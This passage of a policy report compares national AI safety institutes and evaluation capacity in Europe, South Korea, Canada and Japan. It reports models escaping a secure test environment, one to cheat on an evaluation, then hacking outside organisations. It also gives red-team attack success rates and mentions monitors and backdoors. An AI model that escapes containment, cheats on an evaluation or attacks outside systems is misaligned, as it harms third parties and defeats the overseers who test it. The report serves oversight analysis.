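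The office also has outside advisers. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The Commission may appoint any of the experts directly to evaluate a model on its behalf, which makes the panel more useful than an ordinary advisory committee, but 60 people with other jobs can't replace a permanent testing team.

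### Buying tests, and the capacity promised for 2027

The Commission also pays contractors for evaluation work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of this work in a tender called *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, with separate lots for dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The total is a small fraction of the £66 million that the British institute reports for a single year. A regulator can reasonably buy tests if it employs enough people to specify them and to notice when a contractor's result is wrong.

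Finding independent contractors is harder. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, it has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or funding with any AI provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible because the best testers often work for the companies they test, but it narrows a pool that is already small in Europe. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading external evaluators who test models before release are based outside the EU.

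The Commission's remedy is to fund an "EU evaluation capacity", which it announced alongside the plan and expects to be operational in 2027 (European Commission, 2026). It will invite organisations to apply to set this up. Testing for cyberattack abilities is compulsory, and the plan also mentions biotechnology. The new evaluators would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work, give early warning of new risks, and offer providers a European option for outside evaluations. Their results would also help the AI Office.

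The capacity will not certify models or, under the plan, have the power to demand access to them. It would therefore work much like the British institute, with companies deciding whether to use it, except that a regulator with real powers would read the results. That could make companies more cautious about what they share. A lot depends on who pays for the tests and who owns the findings, which the plan does not specify.

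Two other projects in the plan are easy to confuse with the evaluation capacity. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform where European organisations can try out AI for cyber defence. The organisations must arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs. The platform will not be used to check whether models comply with the Act. The Commission is also writing guidance on how developers should give European organisations access to restricted cyber models, including what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The guidance creates no new obligations for developers. Both projects were due by the end of 2026.

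### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of the Commission's authority came from accidents in American laboratories. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped a secure test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

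The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

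OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Virkkunen discussed the requests publicly without naming the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

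On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

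These questions concern how companies contain their own experiments, and the Commission can pursue them without running any tests itself, which suits an office with a small technical staff. Someone in Brussels still has to judge whether a company's account of its network isolation is adequate, and the British institute's own accident in July showed how easily experienced testers get isolation wrong.

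### Does the Act cover a laboratory accident?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In October some lawyers argued that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident, since both happened during testing. But according to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

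The wording of the Act supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that duty would be much weaker if it began only at release. But even then, it would still apply to companies that keep developing a model they already sell. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, and the companies could answer that this exception is meant for planned trials outside a laboratory, which these were not.

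The outcome may depend more on the facts about each model than on the wording. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market, so it would be a poor defence for a test of a model that Europeans could already use. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely raise that. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. This suggests the company took the reporting duty seriously, though it may have notified the EU as a precaution without accepting that the Act applied.

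The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it, but it isn't necessarily the better reading of the law. If the lawyers are right, European authority begins roughly at release, and developers could run their riskiest experiments, with safeguards switched off, outside the strictest AI law in force. British testers, who have access by invitation, would then see a model before the regulator with the power to ban it.

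Politics may limit enforcement more than the exemption does. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool but thinks substantial enforcement is unrealistic once it becomes a real burden, because a frontier developer can turn to the American government and use its own economic weight to avoid it. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add much to California's. The Commission has kept pressing two of the most prominent American developers for months, which is some evidence against his prediction about enforcement. But answering letters takes developers little effort, and the Commission hasn't yet tried the burdensome measures that his prediction concerns.

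### France: an institute made of other institutes

The Commission holds the right to demand access, but member states can build their own testing skill. France did so in January 2025 by creating the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA), without setting up a new legal body. INESIA links four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly. Its tasks are to analyse risks to national security, give regulators technical support, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models.

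The people who do the work therefore have other employers. This arrangement let France start quickly with experienced specialists, and LNE was testing AI products long before anyone founded a safety institute. But the four organisations must divide their time between frontier models and everything else they do. A director who can't hire or reassign staff will struggle to put a large team on a new model the week it appears.

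France, like Britain, has the advantage of a domestic company that trains general-purpose models. That company, Mistral, has published little about safety, at least for its early models. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023), the paper on its first model, reports a test with 175 unsafe prompts. The model declined all of them when a recommended set of safety instructions came before each prompt. The researchers also had the model judge whether prompts were acceptable. It recognised 95.6 percent of the acceptable prompts, and 99.4 percent of those it classed as acceptable were acceptable.

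These scores are good, but the test was easy because nobody reworded the prompts to get past a refusal. Mistral also released the weights, so anyone could run the model without the safety instructions. Mistral's July 2024 announcement of a much larger model, Mistral Large 2, included results for code, mathematics and languages but none for dangerous abilities. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold.

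The AI Act's duties did not yet apply then. Mistral has since signed the Code of Practice, so any model it sells above the European threshold should now come with systematic tests and a report to the AI Office. The public may not see that report, and the Act gives INESIA no right to it, although French officials could presumably ask a French company for more than they could get from an American one.

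### Germany: an institute still to be designed

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). The idea had gained attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. The institute will analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and work on common standards with partners abroad. When Wählisch reviewed the plans in early September, most of the decisions that will determine how useful the institute is were still open.

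Four cities were competing to host the institute. Munich offered its technology companies and research community, Berlin its closeness to the federal ministries, Darmstadt its engineering and cybersecurity expertise, and Saarbrücken its well-known computer science research cluster. The choice will affect whom the institute can hire, but Wählisch rightly considers the mandate far more important.

Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants a research body that studies the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty and stays out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also study privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and policing. Their proposal is reasonable, since the EU has postponed its rules for standalone high-risk AI systems until December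 2027. But the narrower mandate looks better for the first few years, because few people in Europe can test a frontier model, and an institute that also had to cover hospitals and job applications might never bring enough of them together.

The government also has to decide what happens when the institute finds something dangerous. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction, when the institute must involve the AI Office or Germany's cybersecurity and network regulators, and when the public should be told. He also wants the institute to have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that a new government cannot easily redirect its research.

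EU membership gives Germany a possible answer that Britain lacks. DE-AISI could pass serious findings to the AI Office, which can order a company to act. The Commission might also appoint the institute's experts to carry out evaluations, which would give them the deep access that the July regulation allows. But the Commission must consider experts' recent contracts with developers when it judges their independence. If DE-AISI obtains models through access agreements like the British ones, those agreements could count against it when the Commission chooses testers.

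## South Korea: national models trained from scratch

South Korea has paid its companies to train large language models from random starting weights, while the British institute and the EU's AI Office examine models that others build. Only about two dozen national projects worldwide have trained models this way, so South Korea is a good place to look for evidence on whether building a model teaches people how to make one safe.

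South Korea's national AI programme has some safety research capacity. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, published no safety results with its first national model in January 2026. By August it had written its own attacks in Korean, tested them on four models and published the results, some of which were unfavourable to the company. But SK Telecom was testing its own product, and the ministry that runs the programme announced no separate safety score when it decided which teams to keep.

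### Five teams, then three

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025, seeking a Korean model at least 95 percent as good as the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 it chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The ministry praised their technical record and their plans to build from scratch (The Korea Times, 2025, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*). The teams had also offered to let other companies use their models commercially. In return, the state gave them graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, and other help.

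The teams presented their first models at the end of December. Two weeks later the ministry dropped two teams, although it had planned to drop one. NC AI had a low benchmark score, while Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but failed the test of independence, according to Digital Today. The ministry added another startup, Motif Technologies, in an extra selection round and eliminated it in August 2026. That left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

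Each of the three teams now gets the use of chips that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months. This figure comes from a ministry briefing transcribed in Korean in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). Officials also said they had scored the August round out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' opinions. The benchmark score combined a 25-point index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a 15-point test by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. Ten of the user points came from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry had picked at random and screened for conflicts of interest.

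None of these headings is safety. The breakdown doesn't show whether the agency's test included any safety questions or whether the experts took safety into account. The ministry attributed its three eliminations to benchmark scores, independence and, for Motif, usability. First and last place were only four points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the experts' scores and five in the users', so even a safety score worth five points could have changed who stayed.

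Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. During the evaluation there had also been complaints that teams were tuning their models to the published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorising. A safety score would need the same kind of check, because a team can also train its model to refuse a known list of attacks.

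### What "from scratch" ruled out

The project's rules required a domestic model whose developers had done everything themselves from the design onwards, including the pre-training. Naver Cloud had reused the weights of foreign open-source encoders, the components that turn an input such as an image into numbers that a language model can process. The licence allowed this, but an official told The Asia Business Daily that teams could use open-source material only if they completely cleared the weights and retrained with data they had acquired themselves. He said that the company had not, as far as he knew, asked about the reuse beforehand, and that it explained itself after the evaluation had begun.

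The ministry was strict about weights but allowed a lot of other borrowing. SK Telecom took the attention mechanism in its model, A.X K1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Upstage kept the layout of its first entry close to those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese GLM-4.5, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). In its second entry, Upstage set about 2.3 percent of the parameters to values from the first (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). This is presumably within the rules, since the older weights were Upstage's own.

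The training text is a bigger gap in the claim of training from scratch. SK Telecom used open-source models, including some of its own, to turn existing documents into step-by-step reasoning and to write explanations of technical topics. Its fine-tuning data also included answers from open-source models. A model trained on such text can pick up the mistakes and tendencies of the model that wrote it, even if the two share no weights.

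The from-scratch rule is still useful for safety, because a team that starts from random weights can find out exactly what data its model was trained on, while an engineer who adapts Llama can't. But the ministry wanted independence from foreign suppliers, and the safety benefit depends on whether the team uses that knowledge.

### Building A.X K1

SK Telecom developed A.X K1 in about four months. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which lets it store a lot of knowledge while using only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. Most layers contain 192 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

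In its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom explains how it worked out the size of the project. It assumed 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips running for 75 days, each doing 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ × 75 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

It then used published scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing budget to its performance, to choose the design.

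In the original set-up, each chip ran at about 95 trillion operations a second, a quarter of the assumed speed, largely because of delays in the network between chips. The engineers divided the work differently so that chips exchanged less data over the slow links, which raised the speed to 261 trillion. Using less precise numbers and merging some calculations raised it to 302 trillion. That was still short of the plan, so after several days of training SK Telecom expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips. Pre-training lasted about 73 days and covered roughly 10 trillion tokens. The first 7 trillion gave the model general knowledge, the next 1.66 trillion focused on harder material, and the last 600 billion trained it to handle longer documents.

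The team had also tested parts of the design on a much smaller model. They rejected one promising attention method because it became unreliable with long texts. They also added a second normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within bounds, because it reduced sudden jumps in the error early in training. Fine-tuning a finished model doesn't provide this kind of experience. The final model was competitive with larger-budget open models in mathematics and Korean, but clearly behind them on long documents.

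### Safety training, reported late

The same report contains almost nothing on safety. Its table of fine-tuning data divides about 7.5 million examples into mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use and general material, with no category for safety. SK Telecom used reinforcement learning only to improve instruction following. The evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning and language, and the limitations section discusses networking, budget and the lack of image input.

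SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published in August, mentions that the company's earlier model, A.X K1, was trained on a set of safety examples called ESSA. The A.X K1 report had not mentioned safety training, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that there was none. An omission from a technical report is therefore poor evidence about what a company did, though it does mean that nobody outside the company could judge the work.

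A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active, and SK Telecom trained it from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens. This time the company describes the safety training in detail. The team collected prompts in English and Korean, some harmful and others harmless but easy to mistake for harmful. It assigned each prompt to one of 50 combinations of subject and task, each with its own written safety specification. Another model was then given the relevant specification and wrote an answer. Filters removed answers that contained dangerous details or refused without good reason.

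Later, during reinforcement learning, an AI judge rated the model's replies to hostile prompts on nine scales, including how informative they were. The model was rewarded for replies that were both safe and useful, so refusing everything would not have scored well. Safety examples made up just under 1 percent of the fine-tuning set, or about 83,000 examples, but the share alone is little evidence of how well they worked.

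### The red-team results

SK Telecom measured that with 224 attacks in Korean. Its annotators wrote the attacks or collected them at an internal red-teaming event. More than three quarters were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns, with a median length of six messages and a maximum of 78. This test is harder than the one Mistral reported for its first model in 2023, which used 175 single prompts, and closer to what a determined user does. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded every reply against fixed criteria. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

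| Model | Direct answers | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| A.X K2 | 12.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 66.1 | 40.6 |

The improvement from A.X K1 to A.X K2 is much larger than chance would explain with 224 prompts. For about seven months, anyone could download A.X K1, a state-funded model that failed against most of these attacks, and the public had no figure for its failure rate.

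A.X K2 is much less safe when it reasons at length before answering. In this thinking mode, 30 of the 57 attacks aimed at malicious use succeeded, compared with nine when it answered directly. SK Telecom acknowledges the problem and says it is still working on it. The company obtained most of the model's published ability scores in thinking mode, so it would be misleading to set those scores beside the 12.1 percent. More reasoning made GLM-5.1 considerably safer and left Qwen3.5 about the same, so it isn't dangerous in itself.

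The training data may partly explain this. About 2 percent of A.X K2's direct-answer examples concerned safety, but only 0.5 percent of its thinking examples did. SK Telecom doesn't draw this connection and would have to retrain the model on a different mix to test it.

The comparison with other companies' models warrants caution. SK Telecom trained A.X K2, wrote the attacks and chose the judge, and its staff may have had similar attacks in mind when they prepared the training data. Replies that failed a check on whether they followed instructions counted as unsuccessful attacks, so a confused answer could be counted as safe. The judge is a closed American model, so repeating the test requires access to it. These problems do not account for the weakness in thinking mode, which SK Telecom had an incentive not to find.

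Another of SK Telecom's tests covers factory work, with 836 questions about semiconductors, cars and chemicals, based partly on Korean industrial standards. Of these, 166 have no correct answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, and the model should decline to answer them. A.X K2 did this better than the five Chinese models in the comparison, and had the highest combined score, 69 percent. Its score barely fell when the user insisted on a wrong answer, but dropped to 41.4 percent when a supplied document contained the wrong answer. Qwen3.5's score dropped to 7.8 percent in the same situation. This weakness matters to any company that connects such a model to its own manuals, and a foreign laboratory probably would not have written the questions.

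### What the builders learned

Judging by this record, SK Telecom has learned a good deal about safety training as well as model training. It can write specifications, generate examples, test its model with attacks in Korean and publish an unfavourable result. None of this was visible until the second model. The project gave the team a reason to build another version quickly and an earlier version to compare it with, which is probably the best argument that national training programmes help safety.

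But most of this work happened after pre-training, and a team could do nearly all of it on a downloaded base model. That team couldn't filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, but SK Telecom doesn't describe doing so either. Its filters sorted documents by quality, subject and difficulty, and it masked personal details such as telephone numbers in the text it had collected itself. It also deliberately increased the share of science and engineering text. Not filtering out dangerous material may have been reasonable for a model of this ability, since filtering has drawbacks and A.X K2 is unlikely to teach an expert much about weapons. Even so, SK Telecom could have filtered its pre-training data, which most national projects can't do, and it apparently didn't use that opportunity.

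The tests are narrow too. They measure whether the model agrees to a harmful request and how it handles false or missing information, but not how much it could help someone carry out an attack, which the British cyber ranges test. SK Telecom reports no research on whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being watched, or on detecting bad intentions from its internal activity. The company has the model's weights and complete training history, so it is well placed to start this research.

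Outside the company's reports, *KSAFE-MM* (2026) provides a safety test for models that take both images and text, focusing on risks specific to Korean culture. Its risk categories draw on international regulations, earlier safety research and OpenAI's published accounts of its own models. Using categories from abroad seems a good approach as long as the test cases are local. A.X K2 takes only text, so the test could be used only on a successor that also takes images.

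### A safety law for larger models

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first eliminations. Its duties for the most powerful systems apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act doesn't prescribe particular tests.

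The budget for A.X K1 was one fortieth of the threshold. For the newer models one can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb, six operations for each active parameter and each token:

- A.X K2: 6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴
- Solar Open 2, with 15 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens: 6 × 15 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 0.9 × 10²⁴

Both are below 2 percent of the Korean threshold and also below the EU's, which is lower. The rule of thumb is rough, but its estimates would have to be too low by a factor of more than fifty for either to reach the Korean threshold.

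However, the ministry can require safety tests without the Act, because it supplies the chips and decides which developers stay in the program. It removed one of the country's best-known technology companies over the origin of some encoder weights, so it could also remove developers that score below a minimum on an independent safety test. This would give South Korea more power over its national developers than Britain has over the companies whose models it tests.

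South Korea also has an institution that could run the test. The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and it has taken part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts. It can access SK Telecom's models because the weights are public. SK Telecom credits no outside body with testing the safety of either model. The institute may still have tested them, since it could do so without involving the company, but a developer that had passed an official safety test would normally mention it.

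### The frontier programme

The size of Korean models may soon change. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) from March 2027 on a separate programme to build a frontier model. Officials concluded that the original target had become harder to reach as foreign models improved, particularly after Claude Mythos. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that South Korea needs a frontier model partly to respond to cyber threats, while the existing project will supply cheaper models for industry and public services.

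Critics doubt that the two projects can coexist. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and asks why the government should then continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

The new programme's budget would probably be enough to train a Korean model that falls under the Basic Act's safety duties. The ministry's rental estimate appears to cover about 1,000 chips for each team, or roughly 220,000 won per chip per day. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 chips of the same generation for 70 days. At that rental price and training efficiency, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost around half a trillion won, a tenth of the budget. Failed runs, staff and data would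 add to this, but they would have to multiply the cost several times over to make the threshold unaffordable.

A model of that size would need tests for dangerous capabilities, which SK Telecom hasn't reported for its current models. The teams have one more round to practise such testing. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February, but as of August it had not decided how to score them. Its vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it would first consult the three companies.

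## Canada and Japan: small institutes beside university and company research

In South Korea, the published safety results came from a company testing its own product. Canada and Japan each have a public AI safety institute, but both are small, and much of the expertise is in universities, national laboratories and companies. The Canadian government mostly pays researchers there to do the work. In September 2026 it backed one non-profit laboratory with three times the institute's founding budget. Japan's institute has mostly written guides for companies and shared tools made by others. The Japanese government now wants something closer to the British institute and has begun to fund it.

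### Canada's institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million (roughly £5 million) a year, less than a tenth of what the British institute reports. The money was part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute shares its abbreviation, CAISI, with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the two are often confused. The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but the Canadian institute still used it in October 2026.

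The federal industry department leads the institute and divides its research between two organisations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics, runs a grant programme in which Canadian and foreign researchers propose their own questions. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples of the council's subjects. The council also takes part in joint tests with foreign institutes.

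These two kinds of research produce different capacities. A professor with a grant can spend two years studying why safety training fails, and trains students along the way. But a minister who needs to know within days what a new model can do to the banking system can't redirect a professor, and the professor may not have access to the model. Urgent requests like this need employees who can drop other work, so the council's side of the institute is the part that could grow into something like the British institute.

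The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has been slow to share its testing knowledge with the public. It published the first post in its online series of findings and good practices for evaluators on 8 July 2026, 20 months after the institute opened. The post advises evaluators on what to disclose so that others can understand and trust a result. This is a sensible subject, since a score means little without the number of attempts and the computing budget behind it, but the post doesn't include any test results.

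Ottawa plans to change the balance by expanding the institute. Its June 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises C$50 million for this, which would double the original budget if all of it is new money. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says the expanded institute will track emerging risks, do technical research, and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". If "transparent" means that the institute will publish what it finds and how the developer responded, Canada would avoid a gap that critics have found in British practice. The strategy gives little detail on such points, and CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), a Canadian Press report, calls it "light on timelines and details".

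The strategy includes a promise to work with frontier companies to protect critical systems, but no Canadian law requires a developer to test a model or show it to anyone. Canada has sought influence through diplomacy instead. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September, three days after AI minister Evan Solomon gathered ministers from like-minded countries to discuss safety.

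Canada relies on Britain for knowledge of the newest models. The two governments renewed their partnership on 13 October, as described in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement describes the partnership as combining Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing, which is fair but also implies that Britain does the testing.

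Staff exchanges would help, because people learn to run a cyber range mostly by working on one. But the quality of the information depends on Britain's access, which Washington interrupted weeks before the announcement. The most sensitive reports will travel through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Canada and Britain would therefore have been poor backups for each other in September.

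### LawZero and the grant route

Canada is stronger in alignment research. It has three national AI institutes, Mila in Montréal, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites safety research at Mila and UnBIAS, Vector's tool for reducing bias. The safety institute has also committed C$1 million to the British-led Alignment Project, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported. The new strategy will fund about 70 more AI research positions, though these are not limited to safety.

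In September 2026, Canada and Germany made a much larger commitment, offering up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Bengio won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. LawZero (2026) described the total as "up to" C$300 million, so it could receive less, though some reports treated the full amount as secured.

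LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI to monitor AI agents and keep them within limits. Commercial developers train agents to pursue goals over many steps. Hemmadi (2026) writes in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Scientist AI is meant to work without goals or a memory. The idea is that a system without goals would have no motive to deceive its users, so it could examine an agent's next step and warn them if the step looks dangerous.

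This plan has at least two difficulties. A model can pick up goal-like habits from its training data without anyone intending it, so LawZero has to show that its system lacks goals rather than assume so from the design. The monitor also has to analyze an agent's plan well enough to detect the harm in it. If an agent breaks into a network in 32 steps, 31 of them may look routine. If the monitor has to be nearly as capable as the agent, LawZero will need to keep pace with companies that spend far more on training.

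That may be why so much of the plan concerns computing. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin, and dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. In February LawZero was raising funds to grow to over 200 staff, which could make it a rival to the British institute and one of the largest safety teams outside the frontier companies.

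Solomon described the funding as strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". This is a more useful idea of sovereignty than one limited to data centres and language models, because Canadian researchers would be working on a problem that every country has. If the method works, developers anywhere could adopt it, but none would have to. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, yet two governments are now among its main backers. That need not compromise the research, but it gives ministers a reason to want good news from it.

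As a way to build national capacity, the grants have the advantage of using people Canada already has, on a problem that few governments fund. But they do little to prepare anyone to test the next closed model, and a method for making future systems safe doesn't help evaluate a system that a hospital wants to buy this year.

### Cohere and the missing condition

In December 2024 the Canadian government announced C$240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that trains general-purpose models (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The money covers a third of a C$725 million project to secure computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre, and is nearly five times the safety institute's founding budget. The government says it is meant to help Cohere sell its models and to give other Canadian firms access to computing power.

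In its 2026 strategy, the government calls Canada home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". It can only mean Cohere, which Schwab and colleagues place below the frontier. Canadian evaluators could still learn a great deal from a domestic developer about how training and safety work interact, and they could presumably reach its engineers more easily than engineers in San Francisco.

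If Cohere trains a model above the EU's threshold and sells it in Europe, the strictest testing requirements it faces will be the EU's. The Canadian government had an opportunity to add its own requirements through the C$240 million, since a government that pays a third of a company's computing costs can ask for a safety evaluation in return. South Korea's ministry has the same opportunity with the chips it lends to its national teams.

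### Japan's institute and its borrowed tools

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. The five organisations are the host agency and four national research bodies, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII).

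The institute has a small staff despite all these partners. It had 31 people in April 2026, some of whom also held posts at the host agency or RIKEN. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. The staff count comes from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute. The plan puts the British institute's staff at more than 200, including 90 experts.

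The institute mainly produces guides. One covers which aspects of an AI system an organisation should evaluate, and another explains red-teaming. Others cover data quality, incident response, and the work of a chief AI officer. Guides take few resources to produce and can improve thousands of ordinary tests that no public institute would have time to run. But a team learns less from writing about attacks on a model than from carrying them out.

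The Cabinet Office concludes that the institute has lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and has produced only guides for companies. The institute has also not managed to direct the national laboratories that do have safety expertise, and instead uses what they produce. The NII, which leads the LLM-jp project to develop open Japanese language models, made a dataset for improving the safety of models' answers in Japanese, and the institute provided it to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, and the institute published that under its own name too.

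There is nothing wrong with this division of labour. The dataset is Japanese work and some evidence that people who build national models also learn to make them safer, as SK Telecom did in Korea. It may be better evidence than the Korean case, because others can use the dataset on models that the NII did not train. The problem is maintaining a test after its makers hand it over. If attackers find a new way round refusals, or a developer trains its model on the test questions, someone at the institute has to notice and repair the test. An organisation that mainly distributes other people's tools may have nobody able to do that.

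The Cabinet Office also points out that the institute does not look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, or test whether a model was deliberately built to malfunction or to steer its users' opinions. A guide for companies won't close this gap, because an ordinary business has neither the means nor much reason to search a foreign model for sabotage, and a state would want its own people to do that work.

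### Sixty people, a hundred, two hundred

Japan's government decided in December 2025 to expand the institute. Its draft AI plan called for "immediately" doubling the staff from about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, matching Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 plans for 60 staff in the fiscal year that began that month and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200.

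Some of the new staff will be officials on loan. The Cabinet Office asked ministries for 13 people, each for one or two years. Five would work on data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, three on administration and three on security. One would handle foreign partners and one would survey how people use AI. The institute is recruiting researchers and engineers separately, and its ability to test will depend almost entirely on them. The governing party's digital committee had asked for permission to pay experts more than civil servants earn, which the British institute found necessary.

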